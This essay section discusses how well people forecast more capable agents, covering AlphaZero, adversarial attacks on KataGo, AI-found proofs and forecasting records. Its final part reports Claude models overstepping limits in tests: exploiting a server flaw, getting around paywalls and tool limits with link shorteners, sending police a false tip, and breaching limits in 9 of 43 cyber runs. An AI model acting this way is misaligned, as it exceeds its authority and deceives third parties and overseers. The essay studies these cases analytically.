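The grandmasters had much less trouble recognising AlphaZero's good ideas than foreseeing them. When they saw its solutions, they called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described an idea as "hard to spot" even after seeing it.

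The evidence on understanding is mixed. The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, and even after training they missed more than half the puzzles. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give its standard error as 0.12, but eight gains and two losses with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is therefore somewhat more likely to be due to chance than the published figure suggests, though this is still not very likely.

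The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. They could have tested for this by having a second group of grandmasters study randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. They did run this comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions. The scoring may also be too strict, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, even if another move was about as good.

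Schut and colleagues had trouble explaining the concepts. They could describe the point of each move in their examples, but concede that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. People can apparently learn to find some of these moves without being able to explain the underlying concept.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts can make sense of most of AlphaZero's moves, and that many of the others become clear a few moves later. It also notes that the program rediscovered openings people had played for hundreds of years. On this view, AlphaZero wins by doing what people do, only more accurately and consistently. AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

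The same post estimates that AlphaZero would lose reliably to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. The estimate assumes that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points and extends this to a queen. This conversion may not hold against human opponents, who give a strong program many chances to recover. The post's broader claim about AlphaZero's moves fits the finding by McGrath and colleagues, but the post doesn't count how many of the moves experts could explain.

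Readers of the post replied that Go looks different. One suggested comparing perfect play at noughts and crosses, superhuman chess and superhuman Go, then asking what to expect in domains with even more room for strategy. The suggestion is reasonable, though three games are weak evidence of a trend. In chess, everyone can list the legal moves, and people had studied the game for centuries before engines overtook them. In a newer or more open domain, people will probably have found a smaller share of the good ideas.

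### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trick

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program found a way to beat KataGo that a person can also use. After AlphaGo, Go players might instead have expected the best programs to beat every human every time.

The attacker encourages KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, surrounds the ring loosely, and secures enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will win the game. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. In one game, a person used this attack against a superhuman program. The ring could no longer be saved by move 189, though the person didn't capture it until move 237.

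One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used the trick by hand to defeat KataGo and Leela Zero, two programs that even top professionals can't normally beat. He also won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo, then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. By the Elo formula, that score would put him about 460 points above the program, but he obviously wasn't a stronger player in general. The formula assumes that a single number describes how well a player does against everyone, and this trick breaks that assumption.

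Anyone who forecast these games from the programs' records would have greatly overestimated the programs, because those records came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, not looking for a particular flaw. KataGo did worse than its record suggested against an opponent that knew its weakness. Records can also lead people to underestimate a program, as when Lee Sedol expected too little of AlphaGo after watching it beat a weaker player.

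The trick is compatible with Vinge's Principle, because the researcher only had to predict that the program would neglect the ring, not most of its moves. Makarov similarly found that, for simple game-playing machines, beating a known opponent takes far less memory than beating every opponent of the same size. But a computer discovered the weakness by playing against KataGo over and over, and people then learned to use it, rather than foreseeing it by thinking about Go.

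KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained a new attacker, which won 56 per cent of its games against the improved program even when KataGo searched 65,536 lines of play before each move. The new attack used a larger, more elongated ring. It won less often than the original attack had against undefended versions, so the training reduced the weakness but did not remove it. Another attacker used a different method, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. After the first attack, people could reasonably predict that a repaired program would still have some weakness of this kind, but not what form it would take.

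### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematicians don't have ratings, but they write down their conjectures before anyone proves them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about the limits of every possible agent, and AI systems refuted it in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, the problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2^n steps. People found faster methods, but according to the hypothesis, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c greater than zero.

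Anthropic published a refutation separate from OpenAI's. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes a method that, for any positive c, however small, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. The o(n) in the title means a quantity that grows more slowly than n. An internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, found the core of the method on 16 October without human input.

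Genewein and colleagues list the refutations among results that could become cheap for almost anyone to reproduce if the cost of running AI keeps falling. A forecaster who treated the hypothesis as a firm limit would have underestimated every sufficiently capable agent, human or machine. Unlike failing to guess a chess move, this is an error about which options exist.

Careful researchers had some protection against the error because they usually wrote that a problem was hard if the hypothesis was true. Those statements are still correct, though no longer useful. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, so 3-SAT may still be impossible to solve in the much shorter times that computer scientists call polynomial.

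People did not foresee the algorithm, but they had no lasting difficulty recognising or understanding it. Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which they could hardly have done without understanding the main idea. People most likely missed the algorithm because they had looked in the wrong places, or had stopped looking because they believed the hypothesis. The algorithm resembles the overlooked scientific theories that Stanford collected, which later scientists had no trouble understanding.

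### Proofs of things people already believed

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and most mathematicians had long believed it. In that sense people had foreseen the result but had not proved it.

Alpöge also foresaw part of the route to the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A person could therefore choose a promising direction for a more capable agent and then be unable to keep up with the details. Yudkowsky's passenger knows where the car is going but not which turns it will take, while Alpöge seems to have known some of the turns as well. One participant's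 brief account can't establish how much of the proof he could have predicted.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months, but Lean's community certified it the next day. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days after the release, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version too.

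A proof checker lets people reliably recognise a valid formal proof without understanding it. Yudkowsky's eleventh-century house owners had no such device for judging a sketch of an air conditioner. Most plans outside mathematics, such as business strategies and medical treatments, also have no mechanical test of whether they will work. By early December 2026, mathematicians had had the shorter version of the proof for less than two weeks, which is too little time to tell how much of it they will be able to explain.

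The evidence is better in the case of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. It concerns how much of a body of data a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question about it. The conjecture implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, which its AI system had found on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean has confirmed it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

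People had guessed the theorem but failed to prove it, and they understood the proof when an AI system supplied one. Deutsch's view of humans as universal explainers would predict this, but a single proof that experts could follow within weeks is a weak test of that view. The theorem also gives forecasters a firmer limit on every agent, which AI proved in the same few weeks that it removed another supposed limit.

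### How surprises become famous

The famous cases in games and mathematics are all a selected sample. Suppose experts forecast how a program will do on 100 tasks, and guess too low on 50 and too high on 50. If people retell only the cases where the program did better than expected, every story will show experts underestimating it, even though their forecasts had no bias in either direction.

The examples discussed here are a selected sample. AlphaGo and Lee Sedol made about a thousand moves in five games, and most people who have heard of the match know of one or two. Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ideas and discarded nearly everything else. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, but only a few AI proofs have become widely known. There is also no famous story of a mathematician correctly expecting an AI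 system to get nowhere on a problem. The Go programs that lose to a trick are a selected case too, because people remember them for how unexpected the result was.

Some conclusions hold despite the filter. A single refutation shows that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was not a real limit, however many other supposed limits have held. One grandmaster's failure to find AlphaZero's move shows that world-class players sometimes miss such moves. But selected cases can't show how often people underestimate more capable programs, or by how much on average.

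The studies of ordinary chess moves avoid this problem because the researchers counted every position that met conditions they had set, whether or not the move was surprising. Researchers could do the same for mathematics by choosing a hundred open problems, asking experts how far an AI system will get with each, and publishing all the answers and results.

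## The record of forecasts and test runs for AI systems

Several groups have asked people to forecast AI progress with numbers and dates, and later published how the forecasts turned out. Most of the questions concern a level of ability, such as the share of a set of maths problems that the best AI system will solve by the end of a year. Someone could answer every such question correctly without knowing what the same system would do with a web browser and a vague instruction. Although the record for ability is now fairly long, the record for behaviour is short and consists mostly of things that people noticed afterwards rather than predicted.

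### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to estimate threats to humanity and some related shorter-term developments. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions to have an answer, out of 172. Four of the results showed AI systems doing better than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual result.

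| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the forecast chances of results at least this good, a calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50 per cent over many questions, because results would fall above and below the middle of the forecast equally often. With four independent questions, the average would be 9.7 per cent or lower about once in 1,000 times, and 24.6 per cent or lower about once in 25. But the questions weren't independent. One unexpectedly good method of training language models could raise all four results, so they may be closer to one large surprise than to four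 separate ones.

The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

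Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individuals did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the present trend would continue. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The finding doesn't imply that extending a trend line in 2022 would have predicted the Olympiad result.

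### The survey for 2025

Around the beginning of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI. They expected much faster AI progress than most people do, and half thought machines would be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030.

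| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
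| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on the other two tests. Four of the five scores were above the median forecast, which is weak evidence of a bias toward low forecasts. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below the median, four or more would be above it in about 19% of surveys.

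A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI used these explanations to guess why forecasts were wrong. Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low had not extrapolated from earlier scores. They said only that the problems looked hard, in effect judging them by their own ability. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a security test for fear of scrutiny. This mistake about the companies' motives would lower a forecast even if the forecaster had judged the AI systems correctly.

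Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated average maximum. A score of 1 on this test matches a reference solution by human experts, and the estimated best possible scores for its problems average about 1.82. People can expect too much of a capable system because they haven't checked how much room for improvement the task leaves.

The largest underestimate was of revenue. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI portion dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was actually about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure accounts for about 40 per cent of the shortfall. The rest arose because forecasters underestimated growth, which was nearly fivefold. Lee Sedol's forecast had a similar weakness, since he judged AlphaGo by games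 that were five months old. But revenue also depends on prices, sales and customers' budgets, so someone can underestimate it without underestimating what the systems can do.

### Forecasts that were too high

For much of the history of AI, the best-known forecasting errors were overestimates of progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do.

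Recent predictions by prominent people have also often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects what it calls the "loudest public predictions", had settled five of its eleven predictions by September 2026 and counted four as wrong. The wrong predictions were that radiologists would soon be obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

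Five predictions chosen because they drew attention show how much the record depends on whose forecasts someone collects, but they can't show how often people overestimate AI. A bold claim about next year gets attention, and the person making it may also be raising money or selling a product. A superforecaster who gives an event a 2 per cent chance has no such reason to exaggerate, and has usually done well in other fields by expecting less change than other people do.

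### What people expected of 2026

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with the results. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

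In August 2025 Todd joined a panel of forecasters and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best systems scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most of the panel also expected that at the end of 2026 AI systems would have an 80 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. They reached that level by April 2026. But forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

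Underestimates show up before overestimates when forecasts have a deadline. A forecast that a score will reach 32 per cent by December is already too low if the score is 40 per cent in June, but nobody can show that a forecast is too high until December. If half of a set of forecasts will turn out too low and half too high, anyone who scores them in October will find only underestimates among the errors. This can explain some of Todd's results, because several of the forecasts had a deadline at the end of 2026, and he thinks one of his own, $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies, may prove too high. It can't explain a score of 94 per cent where the panel had expected less than 32 per cent.

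If an event is forecast for 2054, it can happen early at any time, but nobody can call it late until then. Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes of a million dollars each in 2000, are a clear example. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts whose median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Their figure for 2030 was 20 per cent, according to a summary by Victoria Bazir. Todd himself gave 7 per cent for the end of 2027.

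The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035, though many of them don't update their answers often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof was a huge surprise even after the year's earlier results, which included 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released in October.

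These questions asked about different events. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the system to work without human guidance and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet those terms, so the median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters, has not been refuted. Another Metaculus question, by the user isinlor (2020), asked whether AI would solve the next of the problems to be solved. In late 2025 the forecast was 38 per cent, much higher than the estimates for particular years.

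People may now expect too much. After the Riemann proof, the prediction market price for a solution before 2028 to P versus NP, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, rose from about 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks 5 per cent was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

### Whether the errors share a direction

Since 2022, careful forecasters have mostly underestimated AI systems' test scores and AI companies' revenue. People who follow AI closely have underestimated them less, and on some questions not at all. This pattern does not hold for forecasts of public concern about AI, and Simon made the opposite error. The recent record covers one group of forecasters in a period of fast progress, so it is not enough by itself to establish a general rule about how people judge more capable agents.

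Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that the recent errors need explaining. Even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes be wrong on many questions at once if the answers depend on the same thing, and nearly all of these questions depended on whether AI progress would speed up. Alexander thinks forecasting methods that work in every other field seem to fail for AI, because the errors have gone in the same direction every year. A few years of related errors are stronger evidence of bias than one year, but much weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests.

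The cause also seems to differ from the one in the experiments on incomplete lists. People can forecast how many FrontierMath problems an AI system will solve without thinking of a proof. Todd blames his low forecasts mainly on the rate of progress, which had increased in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, and it would have produced overestimates if progress had slowed.

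### Pooled judgment and trend lines

In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The pooled forecasts did slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend. A 2026 study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often things happened in 12 fields, but were systematically biased in some important areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Pooling removes errors that differ from person to person but not an error that most people share, which is why the median of 421 forecasts still underestimated revenue by almost half.

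Someone who extends a trend doesn't have to imagine what an AI system will do or judge how hard a task looks, but must still choose the measure, the starting date and the shape of the line. Suppose the odds of a correct answer on some test quadruple every six months. A score of 2 per cent will rise to about 8 per cent, then 25, 57 and, after two years, 84. A straight line through the first two scores would predict only 24 per cent by then. Todd made this type of error when he treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as much smaller than one from 10 to 20.

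The same curve flattens near the top, so extending a straight line there overestimates scores. Some forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified had argued that scores quickly approach the maximum once they start to climb. Epoch AI counted the problems that at least one model had solved and got 87 per cent, close to the forecast of 88, but the best single system solved fewer.

Since early 2025 many forecasters have relied on the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, considers this trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming. In a 2026 update, the group reported that AI progress in programming over the previous few months had been faster than its members expected. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among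 the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. However, *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are trend lines that plot a model's performance against computing power instead of time. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. They found that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in the most efficient way. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies loss by about 0.89. OpenAI later predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

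A model's loss is easier to predict than its abilities. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the chance of getting each step right rises smoothly as a model improves. At 50 per cent per step, the model completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. It succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts when the chance per step is 80 per cent, 35 per cent when it is 90 per cent, and 90 per cent when it is 99 per cent. Someone who records only completed tasks will see almost no progress for a long time, then a rapid rise. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently sudden abilities come from scoring of this kind. A forecaster who gives credit for each step can see the improvement earlier, but has to know what the steps are.

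A trend can also reverse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a task in which models judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds at the time, even if it then lost. Earlier models became worse at this as they grew, because they judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly. Extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated GPT-4 on this task, even though the prediction of its loss (its error in predicting text) was accurate.

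Genewein and colleagues conclude that scaling laws have been accurate over a limited range and that simple ones sometimes break down. To turn them into forecasts with dates, people must also forecast computing power. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly improvements of 1.5 times in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms, for a total of about 11 times a year. Some estimates of the improvement in algorithms are nearer 6 times than 3, which would raise the total to about 22 times a year. After three years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of eight.

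### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast elections, wars and prices, and people dispute whether they have caught up with the best human forecasters. The dispute became prominent in July 2026 with *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), which reported, among other things, a company founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. That account is weak evidence, because the founder had a product to sell and people who lose money are less likely to publicise their results. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* replied that Alexander too readily assumed the systems would keep improving.

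Better evidence came later that month from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports on a test comparing AI systems with superforecasters. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the newer questions.

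Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to this design. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where fast access to data helps more than judgment. The organisers also test many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. The Institute's later results on prediction-platform questions partly address the complaint about data, but not the one about the old human score.

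Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that AI systems could compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers them close, though he works with a company that makes one. On ordinary questions, the best systems are about as good as the best people, and nobody has shown convincingly which are better.

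AI forecasters can help test whether people underestimate AI progress because of something peculiar to human minds. Alexander writes that the top AI forecasters underestimated AI progress along with the human ones. Mowshowitz describes a case in which Claude gave a 0.05 per cent chance to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its largest error was not treating the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist. These systems learned from human writing and used the same records as human forecasters, so their errors aren't independent evidence about bounded reasoners in general. But they do make it harder to blame the underestimates only on human memory or emotion.

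### Predicting which answers a model will get right

People who use an AI system have to predict whether it will handle the question in front of them, which is narrower than predicting its average score. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make this prediction in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people a question and whether a person or a model had answered it correctly, and asked what this implied about a different question. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks.

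People judge what an AI model can do using patterns that work fairly well for other people. Someone who can solve a university physics problem can almost certainly add two fractions. A language model may solve the physics problem and still fail to add the fractions, so the same inference is less reliable for models. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it.

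Suppose people trust a strong model with 100 questions and it gets 90 right, while they trust a weak model with only 50 and it gets 49 right. If each correct answer scores 1 point and each mistake loses 20, the strong model scores 90 − 200 = −110 and the weak one scores 49 − 20 = 29. The strong model is more capable, but it makes mistakes where people don't expect them. Its users overestimated it on the questions they gave it, and may also have underestimated it on harder questions they kept for themselves.

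In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that their subjects treated an AI system's failure on a task that people find easy, or its success on one that people find hard, as strong evidence of its general ability. People can therefore trust a system too little after one silly mistake, or too much after it solves one hard problem. They make these errors because they judge the system by what is difficult for humans, while different tasks are difficult for AI systems.

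Lexin Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), rated questions on 18 scales for the knowledge and skills they require, then measured how well models did at each level of each scale. They used each model's resulting profile to predict whether it would answer a new question correctly. These predictions were better than those of methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tests. The profile doesn't predict what a model will do when there is no set question and it can choose among many actions.

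### From a small test to millions of uses

If a model behaves well in 1,000 test conversations, its developer can be fairly sure that bad behaviour is uncommon, but not that it is absent. A behaviour that occurs in 0.3 per cent of conversations has about a one in twenty chance of not appearing in 1,000 of them. Over a million conversations, it would occur about 3,000 times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues proposed a better way to use a small test. For each query, they estimate the chance, however small, that the model would give a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it gave one. They call this chance the elicitation probability. The highest value in the sample matters most, because a larger sample will contain queries with even higher values.

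They found that the highest values grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. Suppose, for illustration, that −log₁₀ p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Queries | −log₁₀ p | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
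| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 56% |

A developer who tested 100 queries would probably never see a rare behaviour, but could fit a line to the queries' probabilities of producing it and predict, for example, that at least one of 100,000 queries would produce it about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for several kinds of behaviour, including giving dangerous chemical information and taking actions to gain power, on up to a thousand times as many queries as the forecasts were based on. The forecasts could anticipate behaviours that the smaller tests had not shown.

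This is an important success for predicting behaviour, since it gives a rate for something nobody has yet seen. The forecast holds only if the test queries resemble those the model will later receive. This fails when people deliberately search for a query that produces the behaviour, because they will find one sooner than random sampling would. The developer must also name the behaviour in advance, because nobody can estimate the probability of an answer without a way to recognise it.

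### Actions outside the test plan

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes behaviour that the company had not planned to test. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required payment or a special code, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in incidents it had reported earlier that year.

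At a general level, most of this was foreseeable. Bostrom's reasoning about useful intermediate aims implies that an agent with a task will tend to look for ways around whatever blocks it. But nobody could have worked out from that argument that they should watch for link-shortening services. The argument is even less useful for predicting that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, would tell a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description. The tip was false, and it is hard to see what goal it served well. People failed to foresee it, but not because they had underestimated the model's ability.

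The October report can't show how often such things happen, because it describes selected cases without counting all the occasions on which Claude could have done something similar. Nobody had recorded a forecast beforehand, either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a count for a separate security test by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted limits in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, someone who ran the test once would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing no breach, and someone who ran it five times would still have had a 31 per cent chance.

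Repeating a test makes it more likely to catch a behaviour that appears occasionally, but only if the test can record that behaviour. Test designers choose in advance which situations to include and what to count. Suppose a company tests whether an AI agent will spend money without permission by giving it 1,000 shopping tasks and counting the unapproved purchases. If the agent makes only approved purchases but invents a complaint to get a discount, the count will be zero. Running a million tasks would make the company more confident that the agent doesn't spend without permission, but it would not reveal the invented complaints.

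To catch an unexpected behaviour, a test must include a situation that can produce it, the agent must behave that way during the test, and someone must notice. If the chances of these are 10, 20 and 50 per cent, the test will catch the behaviour only 1 per cent of the time. Designers can raise the first and last chances almost to 100 per cent for a behaviour they have in mind. Tests therefore tend to be most reliable for the behaviours people already expect, and a good result is the weakest evidence about the others. If the only way to learn what an agent will do is to run it, as with an irreducible process, designers can't identify these other behaviours by thinking harder about the agent.

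Designers can also be wrong about the test itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which a configuration error gave Claude internet access, although its instructions described a simulation with none. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

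A search of this size can find things that no test was designed to measure, because it covers whatever the agent did. But it depends on knowing what to look for, which in this case was signs of an internet connection. Someone who reads a random sample of records without a checklist may notice something stranger, but can read only a tiny share of the 481 million.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This protects website owners from the tests, but it also makes the tests less like ordinary use, in which people give Claude access to the web. The company will therefore have to predict what Claude does on live websites from what it does on imitations.
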